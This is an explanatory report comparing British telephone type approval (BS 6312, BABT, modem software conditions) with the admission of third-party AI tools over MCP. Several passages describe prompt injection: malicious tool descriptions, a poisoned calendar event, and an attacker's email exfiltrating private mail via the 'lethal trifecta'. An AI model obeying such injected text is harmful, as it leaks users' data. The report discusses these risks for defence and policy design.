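# Standard sockets and approval testing as a model for third-party AI components: BS 6312, BABT and AI plugins

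## Interfaces, approval and AI plugins: the basic ideas

Before November 1981, most British homes had a telephone wired to the wall by an engineer, and British Telecom controlled the market for telephones. That month, British Telecom introduced a standard plug and socket, described in British Standard BS 6312, and customers could begin to connect telephones from other suppliers. The plug had to match the published specification, and the telephone had to be approved. The job of approving telephones passed to the British Approvals Board for Telecommunications (BABT), an independent body set up in 1982.

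Companies that run the most capable AI models now let outsiders connect components to those models, much as telephone networks let outsiders connect telephones. Products that allow this, such as Claude and ChatGPT, are AI platforms. One component searches a mailbox, another contains instructions for filling in a form, and a third may itself be an AI model. The platform's owner and users often don't know the suppliers. Can the rules for connecting unknown suppliers' telephones to a network also work for AI components?

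Nobody seems to have published a comparison that starts from BS 6312. The closest one starts from Carterfone, the 1968 American decision that opened the Bell telephone network to outside equipment. The parallels between the British regime and AI components are therefore this report's own inferences, except where a source is named.

### Fitting, permission and behaviour

When people say that a device "plugs in", they conflate three different facts: it fits the socket, someone with the authority to do so has permitted the connection, and it behaves acceptably once connected.

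A cheap telephone sold on a market stall in the early 1980s might have a BS 6312 plug that fits the socket and connects to the line, so the buyer hears a dialling tone. The buyer may use it only if that model has approval, which the shape of the plug doesn't show. How the telephone behaves is a separate matter, since an unapproved telephone can be electrically faultless and an approved one can develop a fault. Some faults cause network harm, meaning damage or disturbance to the network, its staff or its other users. For example, a bad power supply may put a dangerous voltage on a wire that an engineer is about to touch. Tinny sound is not network harm, because it affects only the telephone's owner.

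An example is a tool that lets an AI application search a user's email. It fits if it exchanges messages with the application in the expected format. It has permission if the user, the user's employer or the platform has agreed that this supplier's tool may read this mailbox. Its behaviour is what it does with the mail. One version returns the messages that match the search, while another also secretly sends a copy of them to its supplier. The two versions can look identical from the application's side.

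An interface standard is a published specification of how two things connect. Relying on one is a problem because it specifies what passes across the connection but not what happens behind it. In Britain, BS 6312 covered the connector, while a separate standard, BS 6305, covered the electrical characteristics of the telephone.

### Testing a sample, or taking the maker's word

Type approval is permission that an outside body gives for a whole product model after testing a sample of it. The sample can represent the other telephones of that model because they are all made from the same drawings and parts, and because a simple telephone is a circuit whose response to a given voltage follows from its components. If the sample draws a safe current, the others will too, within manufacturing tolerances. They will probably still do so next year, because the circuit does not change on its own. The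 telephone network is also fairly uniform, so a test bench can reproduce the conditions that the telephone will meet in a customer's home.

Under self-declaration, the manufacturer formally states that its product meets the rules, without prior approval from anyone else. The technical rules can be the same as under type approval, and a careful manufacturer may run the same tests. But the manufacturer vouches for the product instead of an outside body, and errors are likely to come to light later. Type approval can stop a bad design before it goes on sale. Self-declaration avoids the delay of approval, but relies on later inspection and on penalties to deter false statements.

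Sample testing may suit software even better than telephones when a platform installs a copy and keeps it unchanged, because two copies of a program can be identical. But many AI tools run on the supplier's own computers. The platform sees only the messages, and the supplier can replace the program at any time. A change in a component's behaviour after approval or admission is called drift, and it removes one of the conditions that made the sample worth testing.

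### How a tool connects through MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for messages between AI applications and outside tools, is the closest thing AI platforms have to a common socket. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. The figure a year earlier was about 90 million. Neither figure measures users, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. The current specification was released on 28 July 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the release date for its successor.

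The Model Context Protocol's documentation compares it to "a USB-C port for AI applications". This is a fair description of how components connect, because a supplier builds one connection instead of a separate one for every platform, much as a single cable serves many devices. The comparison does not help with permission or behaviour, since a charger with a perfect USB-C plug can still be dangerous.

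Three pieces of software take part. The host is the AI application that the user sees. It contains a client, which handles the connection to the tool server, a program that offers one or more tools. *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, contains a weather example short enough to follow from start to finish.

The client first requests the server's list of tools, and the server replies with an entry for each one. In the example, the tool's name is "get_weather", its description is "Get current weather information for a location", and its input format requires text containing a city name or zip code. The reply also states how long the client may reuse the list before fetching it again, in this case five minutes.

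The application gives the model these entries along with the user's request. If the user has asked about the weather in New York, the model can select "get_weather" and supply "New York" as the location. It selects a tool largely from the tool description, which is the supplier's account of what the tool does. The client then sends the server a call containing the tool's name and the input. The server runs the tool's code and returns a result, in this case 72°F and partly cloudy. The application passes this text to the model, which can answer the user or select another tool. If the server needs more information to finish, such as a user name, it returns a request for it, and the client repeats the call with the answer included.

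Older accounts of MCP describe an opening handshake, in which client and server agreed on a version and started a session. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed the handshake and the session in July. Each request now includes its protocol version and a statement of what the client can do, so any of a supplier's machines can answer it without knowing about earlier requests.

The protocol allows some checking. Calling a tool that does not exist produces one kind of error, and a tool that runs but fails can report another. A supplier may also publish an output format, which lets the client confirm that a temperature, for example, is a number, but a false temperature in the right format still passes. The project also has a conformance suite, which tests how faithfully software implements the protocol and which maintainers use to score the official software kits (Model Context Protocol,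 2026). MCP therefore has an equivalent of BS 6312 but not of BS 6305. Its specification does include some requirements that affect behaviour, such as that servers must control access and limit the rate of calls, but these are much less specific than a measured electrical limit.

### What MCP leaves open

The official overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) tells hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. However, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so whoever builds the application is responsible for enforcing them.

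Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, breaks the gap into practical decisions: which servers a host may use, how sensitive the data sent to them may be, and which of their tools it may call. Metere works at Enclawed, a company that wanted its AI agent to use Google's tool server for Gmail. The obvious way of connecting it would have given the model every tool the server lists, including any that could delete all the user's messages. Enclawed instead wrote a closed list of permitted tools, including those for searching threads and creating drafts, and its software blocks calls to any other tool before they leave the machine. For servers whose operators take part, Metere also proposes a signed statement of how sensitive the data may be, which the host verifies before the first call.

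All of this controls permission, and Metere acknowledges that it will not stop a malicious server from misusing a tool that the host has allowed. If the search tool copies mail to a third party, the closed list does not prevent it, because search is on the list.

MCP also has something similar to self-declaration. A supplier can attach annotations to a tool, for example to say that it only reads data or that its changes are destructive. In a March 2026 post, the protocol's maintainers described all such annotations as hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A supplier can label a tool read-only and still have it delete files, so clients must distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. A tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive by default, though clients vary in how strictly they follow this rule. The most important difference from a manufacturer's declaration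 is that a manufacturer can be penalised for a false one, whereas the protocol attaches no consequence to a false hint. The maintainers also reported that most clients treat installing a server as the signal to trust it, which comes close to treating any component that fits as permitted.

The same post describes a problem with approving tools one at a time. The programmer Simon Willison calls a combination of three capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of sending information out. Models follow instructions in the text they read, and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's. Researchers have exploited this using a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, together with a calendar server and a tool that runs code. An email search tool already provides the first two capabilities, because it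 brings in both private letters and text from strangers. If the user adds a tool that can send messages, an attacker's email may be enough to get the letters out. A laboratory could therefore correctly approve the search tool, and the user could later make it dangerous by installing another tool.

Even a well-run permission system does not establish what happened after a call went out. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, distinguishes authority to make a call from evidence that an outsider could check, and observes that an operator's logs are only as trustworthy as the operator. The article promotes an open-source project, cMCP, that produces signed records of calls inside protected hardware. Those records currently cover the gateway that calls pass through, and extending them to the tool server is left for later. The distinction between authority and evidence does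 not depend on the project's success. For the email tool, even a perfect record that the platform permitted a search would not show where the supplier sent the results.

### Code, instructions and other models

How much a test can establish also depends on what is behind the interface. The simplest case is ordinary code, such as a weather tool that looks up a city and returns a figure, or an email tool that runs a search. An examiner with the source code can read it, run it on chosen inputs and expect it to behave the same way again under the same conditions. This is the component most like a telephone. The important difference is that a tool's description can instruct the model, while no part of a telephone instructs the exchange. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from a security laboratory at Tencent, point out that the model reads a tool's description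 as trusted context, so a malicious description can steer the model even when the underlying code is harmless.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder built around a text file, consisting mainly of instructions and sometimes including scripts and further documents. The agent (a model that carries out a task over several steps) loads the name and description of every installed skill at the start. It opens the full instructions only when they seem relevant, and the additional files only when it needs them. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF forms, with a script that extracts the fields from a document. Jones (2026), in *Skills Over MCP*, compares skills to product manuals. A method for delivering skills through MCP entered beta in October 2026, so suppliers can now send a skill over the same connection as the tool.

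Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing the rest by reading their files. An audit may well find a hidden instruction to upload data. It is less reliable for predicting what the skill will do, because the text has no effect until a model interprets it, and another model, or the same model given a different user's request, may carry out the same sentence differently. The script in the PDF skill can be tested as a fixed sample, as in traditional approval testing, but the instructions around it need to be tested together with the model that interprets them.

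Finally, another AI model may do the work. A supplier could offer a tool named "review_contract" that accepts a document and returns an opinion written entirely by a model on the supplier's computers. The MCP exchange would be the same as in the weather example: a name, a description, an input format, a call and a result. Nothing in those messages requires the supplier to disclose that a model is answering. An examiner who wanted to approve the tool would have to ask how often the model misbehaves and under which variations of the input, which Yang and colleagues treat as a statistical question. One good answer is weak evidence that even the same model's next answer will be good, whereas a telephone that passes a bench test is strong evidence that the next telephone will pass too.

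## Britain, 1981 to 1985: a standard socket and an independent approvals board

Until October 1981 the Post Office ran Britain's telephone network and supplied most of the equipment in customers' homes. British Telecom (BT) then took over the network and the monopoly. A customer who wanted a second telephone, or a different one, had to book an engineer's visit. BT offered about 25 types of telephone, from four British suppliers: GEC, Plessey, STC and the Thorn-Ericsson partnership. The first three also made equipment for BT's exchanges, so they had good reason not to annoy BT by selling telephones through independent shops.

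Britain already had a form of type approval before 1981, and the new idea was to give the job to a body that did not sell telephones. According to *History of Telephone Equipment Liberalisation in the UK*, from a website about old British telephones, customers got answering machines from suppliers on a list approved by the Post Office. In 1980 the list had 14 suppliers, with more than 70 acceptable machines between them. The Post Office certified each type of machine for safety and compatibility, and each customer had to apply for permission to use one.

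By 1982 an estimated 200,000 independently bought, unapproved telephones were in use on the network. The same *History* describes a London trader, Ron Collins, who imported American answering machines, converted them for British lines and sold them for a fraction of the price of approved ones. Other importers brought in machines that looked the same as approved British models but met American rules. Some of these drew much more current from the line, and their transformers could overheat and catch fire under fault conditions. Others failed to release the line properly at the end of a call. One importer tried to sue BT for income lost through missed recordings, until the fault turned out to be in an unapproved answering machine.

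### The 1981 Act and the interim approvals

Sir Keith Joseph, the Secretary of State for Industry, announced the new policy to the House of Commons on 21 July 1980 (Hansard, 1980). After a transition of about three years, customers would be free to attach equipment that met technical standards and had independent approval. BT would keep the first telephone on each line, along with its wiring. One MP asked whether the government would watch how BT handled approvals of new devices. Joseph replied that an independent authority, not BT, would certify equipment and "protect the integrity of the network". Another MP thought the Post Office's standards were too high. Joseph did not accept that, but he complained that the monopoly had demanded equipment "tailored minutely to British needs", which discouraged manufacturers from making goods for the world market.

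Under the British Telecommunications Act 1981, which became law on 27 July 1981, BT kept its exclusive right to run telecommunication systems, but other people's equipment could connect by either of two routes. If the Secretary of State, or a body appointed for the purpose, had approved a standard for that kind of equipment, the equipment had to conform to it. If no standard existed yet, the equipment itself needed approval from the Secretary of State, an appointed body or, with the Secretary of State's consent, BT. The second route allowed competition to begin before the standards were written, but it also left BT judging its rivals' products for the time being.

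Under the Act, a device counted as connected to BT's system whenever the system was carrying sounds or signals from the device, or the device was receiving sounds or signals that the system had carried. A device that played tones into the mouthpiece of an ordinary telephone therefore needed approval, even though it was not plugged or wired into the system.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) had agreed by February 1981 to write the standards, according to Hansard (1981). It worked by consensus, in committees that included manufacturers and users. That December, a minister told MPs that the time taken ultimately depended on the organisations on those committees, not on BSI's staff (Hansard, 1981). The people who stood to gain or lose from competition were therefore helping to determine when it would start, though the minister saw no practicable alternative if all interested organisations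 were to take part.

Without waiting for the committees, ministers opened an interim scheme on 16 November 1981, run jointly by the Department of Industry and BT. Suppliers could submit extension telephones at once and modems a week later (Hansard, 1981). Early in 1982 BT released the first seven extension models, which its four established suppliers could now sell in competition with it. Most came from BT's own range of decorative telephones. In February the scheme took on nine more models from six suppliers, including Conversation Pieces. In May John Butcher, the junior industry minister in charge of the programme, extended the scheme to a wider range of telephones, devices that stored and dialled numbers, and equipment with a built-in modem (Hansard, 1982). By late November 1982 another 23 companies had been invited to submit equipment, and the scheme had approved a total of 30 items (Hansard,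 1982).

### The socket and what BS 6312 fixed

BT tried out its new plug and socket in Taunton and Carlisle early in 1981, according to *Get plugged in*, a short history of the system. BT introduced them nationally on 19 November, three days after the interim scheme opened. Oftel, the telephone regulator, did not exist until 1984, so the common account that it required the socket can't be right.

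BT had its own reasons for wanting a standard socket. P. A. Burton, one of its engineers, described the design in *The Post Office Electrical Engineers' Journal* (1982). BT was launching a new range of telephones, the Ambassador, and wanted plug-in instruments to become the norm, with a standard electrical interface to the line and fewer wires between extensions. The journal's editors added that the new system would help BT open its own telephone shops. Competitors also needed a socket to gain access to the market, and *New Phones*, a history of British instruments, calls the move away from hard wiring a key requirement of liberalisation.

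Before the new socket, telephones on the same line had their bells in series, so removing one telephone could interrupt the ringing circuit for the rest. *UK Plug and Socket Telephones (PST)* explains that the new system put the bells in parallel, each with its own path across the line, and raised the resistance of each bell from 1,000 to 4,000 ohms. A customer could then unplug one telephone without silencing the others. The first socket in the house, the master socket, also contained three components: a capacitor that kept direct current out of the bell circuit, a resistor that let BT test the line when nothing was plugged in, and a protector against surges such as lightning. Extension sockets contained only contacts. BT kept some protective and diagnostic parts on its own side of the connection, where they did not depend on the quality of the customer's telephone.

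Burton also listed BT's requirements for the connector. It had to survive 1,000 insertions with no loss of electrical performance, and the resistance between plug and socket could not exceed 80 milliohms. The latch had to click audibly into place but give way if somebody yanked the cord. Deep grooves kept small fingers off the contacts.

The British Standards Institution (1982) published the first edition of BS 6312 on 31 July 1982, more than eight months after the socket's national launch, so the standard described a connector that BT and its contractors had already designed. The 16-page second edition, *Specification for plugs for use with British Telecommunications line jack units* (1985), covers the plug's dimensions, its mechanical and electrical performance, access to its electrical connections, its marking, and test methods, including circuits for testing with ringing current and direct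 current.

Other standards dealt with the telephone. On 14 October 1982 the Secretary of State approved the first five together, and Butcher listed them for MPs in Hansard (1982):

| Subject of the standard | In force from |
|---|---|
| Plugs for use with BT's sockets (BS 6312) | 14 October 1982 |
| General safety of equipment connected to BT's networks | 15 October 1984 |
| General requirements for equipment on the public telephone network (BS 6305) | 15 October 1984 |
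| Simple extension telephones | 18 April 1983 |
| Data modems | 17 October 1983 |

Only the plug standard took effect at once. Butcher allowed a period of overlap for the other four, because some suppliers had been designing to earlier, slightly different requirements and could still get approval under the old arrangements.

The five standards form layers. All equipment on the network had to be safe and behave properly on the line, and telephones and modems each had further requirements. An ordinary extension telephone therefore had to meet four of the five standards, and the plug was the smallest part of the work. The Model Context Protocol corresponds to the first row of the table.

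### Several devices on one line

The standards applied to one product at a time, but a household could plug several approved products into the same line. The exchange could supply only a limited ringing current, which the bells had to share. BT therefore introduced the ringer equivalence number (REN) alongside the new socket. According to *Ringer Equivalence Number*, each device has a value that reflects the impedance of its ringing circuit (how strongly it resists the alternating ringing current) and the current it draws when idle. BT's standard telephone, with its 4,000-ohm bell, has a value of 1. The values on one line should total no more than 4.

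Suppose a customer has a modem with a REN of 3 and a telephone with a REN of 1. The total is 4, so both can stay on the line. A second telephone with a REN of 1 would bring the total to 5, and the telephones might not ring. The customer could unplug a device or switch off a telephone's ringer, since a telephone with its ringer off does not count towards the total.

Because the bells are wired in parallel, each adds the same amount to the load, whatever else is on the line. If the bells are treated as simple resistances, four 4,000-ohm bells draw as much current as one 1,000-ohm bell, and a fifth lowers the combined resistance to 800 ohms. A customer can add up the numbers on the labels, so no laboratory has to test the combination.

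The rule was only approximate. BT warned in the manual for one of its later telephones, the Response 75 Plus, that different types of telephone used together were not guaranteed to ring even when the total was below 4. Old-fashioned magneto bells tend to take more than their share of the current, which can leave electronic ringers silent. *Ringer Equivalence Number* advises trying such combinations to see if they work. This was tolerable because the usual result of a failure was a missed call.

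The risk from combining AI tools depends on which capabilities meet in one application, rather than on a total exceeding a limit. An email search tool and a tool that sends messages can become dangerous together, and ten search tools may be safer than that pair. A REN-style label could still help if it stated which parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" a tool supplies. The host would then need a rule about which capabilities may be present together, and some reason to believe the labels.

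### How a telephone got approved

The independent body that Joseph had promised came from the private sector. In July 1981 Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, told the Commons that the government had asked the British Electrotechnical Approvals Board, a test authority already well established in industry, to take on telephones (Hansard, 1981). The board set up a subsidiary for this purpose, the British Approvals Board for Telecommunications (BABT), on 7 May 1982.

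Butcher set out the plan for BABT, a non-profit company, in Hansard (1982). Ten bodies could nominate members of its board, including two government departments, BSI, several trade associations and BT. The electrical board, which would wholly own BABT, would formally appoint them. Fees would fund BABT, with interest-free loans of up to £200,000 to get it started, half from the Department of Trade and half from BT and two trade associations. BABT was therefore independent in that it belonged to a test authority and not to BT or another telephone supplier. However, the industry it judged, including BT, the former monopolist, still helped to choose its board and fund it.

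In 1983, an importer of a simple push-button extension telephone would apply to BABT, send the technical documents and pay a fee of the cost of testing plus 12.5 per cent for BABT's overheads. If the laboratory charged £1,600, for example, the importer would pay £1,800. One figure sometimes given for a telephone is £1,700. The interim scheme was no cheaper, with a minimum of £2,000. The minimum was £1,000 for equipment that did not carry speech, because testing how well a device sent and received speech accounted for much of the cost.

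BABT has no laboratory, so it contracts the testing out, and Butcher told MPs that this got it very competitive prices (Hansard, 1983). The obvious candidate for the work is the telecommunications laboratory that BSI planned to open in July 1982 (Hansard, 1982). The contracted laboratory tests a sample against the standards. If the sample fails, the importer has it modified and the laboratory tests it again.

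The importer should expect that to happen. In the interim scheme, where BT did the testing, retesting was "proving necessary in nearly all cases", according to Butcher in Hansard. The suppliers had chosen to enter the scheme and were paying at least £1,000 each, so the result suggests that testing caught real faults that would have been missed if manufacturers had vouched for their own products. The evidence is not conclusive, because BT had a commercial interest in finding fault with its competitors' products, and some suppliers may have sent in unfinished designs to find out what needed fixing.

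BABT then evaluates the application, documents, manufacturing details and test results, and issues a type approval if the telephone complies. This order of steps comes from an official summary in Hansard (1994), which dates from after the regime had begun to change, but the same elements appear in the 1983 debate. The approval can include conditions, such as limits on how customers may use the equipment.

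Finally, the importer marks the telephone. Approved models carried a green circle, and unapproved ones a red triangle to show that customers must not connect them to the network. Buyers could not tell from the plug whether a telephone was approved, but they could tell from the mark. From 1 November 1982, the Telecommunication Apparatus (Marking and Labelling) Order 1982 required suppliers to mark equipment, and a business that broke the rules risked a fine. A shop could still sell an unapproved telephone if it carried the triangle. A minister said in Hansard that marking orders would protect the network, tell users which equipment had approval, and protect the makers of approved equipment from competitors with lower standards.

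By November 1983, 13 months after the first standards, BABT had received 52 applications for simple telephones and approved one. Setting up and running the board had cost £267,000. Lord Belstead, who gave these figures to the House of Lords, said that more than half of the applicants had either withdrawn on realising that their telephones would fail or had not yet paid (Hansard, 1983). He added that 34 simple telephones had already come through the interim schemes and that much foreign equipment did not suit British lines. By mid-December, BABT had approved five of 94 applications across all types of equipment (Hansard, 1983).

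Those figures show how hard it was for a small supplier to enter the market. It had to pay for testing in advance, would probably have to modify its product, and could not sell it for connection until it was approved. The figures do not show that BABT was slow, because most of the missing approvals were for telephones that were not ready or whose makers had not paid.

### Factory checks and liability

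A laboratory examines only one or a few samples of a telephone, so customers buy units it has not examined. In March 1983, during a debate on legislation to strengthen the approval arrangements, Butcher called the monitoring of factory quality control "an essential ingredient" of type approval for equipment made in bulk. Without it, he said, nobody could be sure that production telephones matched the samples. The government's amendments allowed BABT to require quality control procedures and monitor them for as long as an approval remained in force (Hansard).

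Type approval involved more than the single examination people usually imagine. Factory visits, or the possibility of one, guarded against changes that tests on the original samples could not detect, such as a manufacturer quietly switching to a cheaper capacitor six months later. The minister planned a similar arrangement for firms that maintained office switchboards, with BSI assessing them first and then inspecting them periodically to make sure standards did not slip.

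For an AI tool that runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier's release process is the equivalent of a production line, and a new version can go out several times a day. Testing such a tool once, without checking its releases, would omit the production checks that British ministers considered essential.

Under the interim scheme, suppliers signed what Butcher called the customary agreement, in which they indemnified BT against any damage or injury that their approved equipment caused through its connection to the network (Hansard). If an approved telephone injured an engineer, its supplier had to cover BT's losses, even though BT had tested the telephone. Suppliers therefore had a reason to care about faults that the tests had missed. The fee also covered BT's costs in drawing up the agreement.

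### Taking approval away from BT

In 1982 BT ran the network, sold telephones, tested its competitors' telephones and could approve or refuse many of them. Suppliers complained. In December 1981 an MP asked for an inquiry by the Director General of Fair Trading into BT's delays in testing other companies' equipment. The minister refused, saying the delays were generally regarded as reasonable (Hansard, 1981). The following June another MP, Eric Cockeram, compared BT to a cuckoo that pushed other fledglings out of the nest, alluding to Buzby, the cartoon bird in BT's advertisements. Butcher conceded in Hansard that there was "some feeling that BT has become rather predatory".

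The government moved responsibility for approvals from BT to BABT in stages, because BABT could approve only the categories of equipment that had standards, and BT had the laboratories and expertise for everything else. BABT's terms of appointment required it to treat all applications equally, including BT's. For categories that BABT had not yet taken over, a regulatory affairs directorate inside BT made the decisions, and Butcher described it as "strictly separate" from the parts of BT that competed for sales. BT and the department consulted informally on doubtful cases.

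By November 1983 Butcher had decided to put that on a formal basis. From 1 December BT needed the Secretary of State's consent each time it approved equipment that it supplied, and the Secretary of State first had to check that BT could fairly give the approval (Hansard (1983)). The change dealt with favouritism towards BT's own products, but BT could still decide on a competitor's product in a category that BABT had yet to reach. The remaining protections there were the internal separation and the Secretary of State's power to order BT to stop discriminating unduly over the connection of approved equipment.

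Testing was harder to separate from BT than approval was. In June 1984 an MP asked for details of equipment sent to BT's laboratories, including items referred by BABT, and the dates each was sent and approved. Butcher declined because individual applications were commercially confidential (Hansard, 1984). A supplier could therefore have its telephone approved by an independent body but still depend on engineers at BT, its competitor, for the test evidence. No public figures showed whether BT tested some products faster than others. An AI company that reviews outside tools while offering its own has much the same conflict of interest, and it is often the only one that knows enough about its model to do the testing.

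### The 1984 Act and the end of the monopoly

The Telecommunications Act 1984 ended BT's exclusive right to run telecommunication systems and rebuilt the approval rules around licences. BT now ran its network under a licence, and a schedule to that licence authorised the connection of other people's equipment (*Licence granted to British Telecommunications to run telecommunication systems* (1984)). Section 22 of the Act allowed the Secretary of State to approve equipment for connection. The new Director General of Telecommunications, who headed Oftel, could also approve equipment with the Secretary of State's consent. BABT continued to do the approval work under delegated powers.

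Much of section 22 put existing practice into law. An approver could require an applicant to satisfy another body, such as a laboratory, and could make approval conditional on further checks "from time to time", which gave factory monitoring a clear legal basis. Before designating a standard, the Secretary of State or the Director General had to publish the proposal, allow at least 28 days for objections and consider any they received. They could also vary or withdraw an approval later. The Act provided for a register of approved equipment (Telecommunications Act 1984), so in principle people could check the register as well as the sticker.

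Bancroft reported in *Long Arm Of BT*, a 1984 article for *Personal Computer News*, that attaching unapproved equipment had become a criminal offence for the first time, with a fine of up to £2,000. The marking offences in the 1981 Act applied to suppliers, and BT had mainly dealt with customers who used unapproved devices by threatening to disconnect them. In extreme cases it had taken people to court for stealing its electricity. BT's line-testing equipment could detect that a customer had more than one telephone attached, and its records would show whether BT had installed the extra one. But approved telephones bought from a shop would also be missing from those records, so BT might have to send somebody to check whether a device was approved, and a BT source told Bancroft that its engineers had "got better things to do".

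On 1 January 1985 BT lost its monopoly on the first telephone, and a customer could replace every telephone in the house with approved models from other suppliers. BT kept its monopoly on extension wiring until 1986, according to *New Phones*. In May 1985 MPs were still asking Butcher to let qualified engineers from outside BT fit telephone sockets, and he acknowledged concern that the existing rules kept competitors out (Hansard (1985)).

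## Modems: how the British regime dealt with software and changing products

A modem converts a computer's data into tones that a telephone line can carry, and converts incoming tones back into data. With the simplest modems, the user dialled the number on a telephone and then switched the line to the modem. By 1984 a program could make a modem dial and answer calls, and anyone could supply that program.

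Type approval relied on a telephone being a fixed circuit. A modem's behaviour on the line also depended on the software inside it and on the computer that sent it commands. A program could make a faultless modem ring the same wrong number all night. AI components pose a similar difficulty, because their behaviour depends on code that the supplier can change and on the model that controls how they are used.

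A columnist in 80-Bus News (1983), a magazine for computer hobbyists, described the harms BT feared. Mains voltage could endanger engineers, and a device that sent too strong a signal could cause crosstalk on other customers' lines, although the columnist was partly guessing at this explanation. The columnist also understood that each modem sold as a kit would need its own approval. This makes sense because every buyer solders a kit differently, so testing one modem doesn't show whether the next is safe.

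### The Gemini GM870

Gemini, a small British computer maker, sold the GM870, a modem on a card about eight inches square that fitted inside a computer. A reviewer in 80-Bus News (1985) examined the card closely and liked it. A transformer built to BT's stricter 5,000-volt specification isolated the card from the line, an optical link detected ringing, and three fuses protected the wires. But the card carried a red triangle, which marked unapproved equipment.

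According to the reviewer, BABT no longer approved a modem card by itself, only together with the computer that would contain it. The GM870 met the specification, so it would be approved, but only when Gemini fitted it in a specified Gemini machine. Anyone who put the card in another computer would have an unapproved modem, and to get it approved they would have to submit the whole system and pay for the tests.

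The reviewer found it stranger still that Gemini could probably have got approval for the same circuit in a separate box with its own power supply and a serial connection to the computer. The owner could then have attached the box to any computer, even one so badly wired that its internal earth was connected to the live side of the mains.

This evidence is second-hand. The reviewer begins with a story, labelled as hearsay, that BT hurried some of its own products, perhaps including the new socket, through approval before BABT could apply tighter rules. The reviewer seems to be calling only that story hearsay, not the rule about cards, but gives no source for either. The *Telecommunications Act 1984* did allow such a rule, since an approval could apply to equipment "of a description specified in the approval" and could be conditional. Panasonic's *Introduction To Line Telecommunications* (2000)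 describes a similar choice for equipment behind an office switchboard, which needed approval either on its own or as part of the system.

BABT's reported distinction between cards and separate boxes is easier to defend than the reviewer allowed. A card takes its power, earth and commands from the host computer, so testing it in one machine tells a laboratory little about how it will behave in another. A separate box has its own power supply, and the laboratory can test everything up to the serial connector. The objection about the badly wired computer is still partly valid, because the circuit's isolation from the line would be the same in a card or a box.

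An AI skill resembles the modem card, since it has no effect until a model interprets it. A platform that followed BABT's reported rule would approve a skill only for use with a named model. A supplier whose skill worked with five models would need five approvals, and five more when new versions replaced those models. A tool made of ordinary code is closer to the modem in a separate box, although its description still needs testing with a model.

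### Software conditions in modem manuals

A stand-alone modem also took commands from a computer, and BABT dealt with this through conditions that suppliers printed in their manuals. *Country-Specific Information*, a chapter of the manual for a Telenetics modem, lists what would invalidate the modem's approval for BT's private circuits (lines that a customer rents between fixed points). The list includes any modification that BABT had not authorised, internal software that BABT had not "formally accepted", and external software that caused the modem to break the standards.

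The manufacturer wrote the internal software, which ran inside the modem, so BABT could ask to see it and accept or reject it in advance. External software ran on the owner's computer. BABT could not have examined every program someone might write for a home computer, so owners could use any program they liked as long as the modem's behaviour stayed within the standards.

Other suppliers printed similar conditions. The *Regulatory Notices* in a Compaq manual also include the condition on internal software, but for the public telephone network. Multitech's *MA6*, another modem manual, includes the condition on external software. *Important Information*, for a fax machine, lists the facilities that BABT had approved, such as storing numbers and redialling the last number. Any other use would invalidate the approval if it caused the machine to break the standards.

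The Multitech manual contains an example of how an owner's program could invalidate a modem's approval. The modem had to start dialling within eight seconds of picking up the line, and users were not to send any sequence of commands that would make it wait longer. Many modems of the period treated a comma in a telephone number as a two-second pause. On such a modem, a program that put five commas before the number would make it wait at least ten seconds and invalidate the approval.

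Some limits were built into the modem instead. For Austria, the Telenetics modem kept a list of up to 16 forbidden numbers and blocked calls to them. After a busy tone or an unanswered call, it allowed 11 more attempts. These limits were firmer than an instruction in a manual, but according to *Country-Specific Information*, switching the modem off and on again cleared the lists.

British owners also had to add up the voltage lost in devices connected in series, a sum similar to the one for ringer equivalence numbers. The line current passes through these devices in turn, and each reduces the voltage. The total loss could not exceed 2 volts, and the Telenetics modem accounted for 1.7 volts, which left 0.3 volts for all the other devices and the wiring between them. Owners who then had difficulty making calls were to contact the modem's supplier, not the network operator (*Country-Specific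 Information*).

### Could anyone enforce the software conditions?

BABT had reasonable control over internal software at the factory, where it could monitor production, but almost none after the sale. BT's line tests could detect an extra device, but not the program running on the computer behind it. The 80-Bus News columnist pointed out in 1983 that even if BT noticed an unapproved device, it would look like an approved one if it satisfied the rules. An approved modem running unaccepted software would have been just as hard to identify until it caused a problem.

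The conditions helped to settle who was to blame, which would have been useful in court after a fault but would not have prevented it. A modem whose approval had lapsed was no longer authorised equipment, so an owner could commit an offence just by loading the wrong program into a modem that was already lawfully connected. Under the *Telecommunications Act 1984*, the owner could plead having taken "all reasonable steps" to avoid the offence.

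Later modems made the condition on internal software harder to apply. IBM's MWave modem ran entirely on software. According to *MWave Modem Support*, a free update early in 1996 raised its speed from 14,400 to 28,800 bits per second, and another late that year raised it to 33,600 on some computers. Under the condition in the manuals, a British owner would have had to wait for BABT to accept each version. MWave owners could also choose their country from a menu. *Mwave in other countries?* (Klovdahl, 1997) quotes a message from one owner who reported that the software then displayed a reminder to check that the modem's line hardware was the right type for that country.

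A contributor to a software mailing list who signed as Alan recalled that certified drivers for ISDN, a digital telephone service, displayed a warning if they detected signs of tampering. As Alan remembered them, European rules left it to the person who plugged in the equipment to do the right thing. A warning helps an owner who has installed the wrong driver by mistake, but someone who has altered the driver on purpose can ignore it.

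BT later gained a better way to identify unapproved equipment, because broadband routers exchange data with the network. DrayTek, a router manufacturer, told British customers that BT's systems could query a router and detect whether it was unapproved. It urged them to install the firmware (the software built into the device) that would pass BT's tests. BT ran this scheme itself, without BABT, and did not accept manufacturers' own certification.

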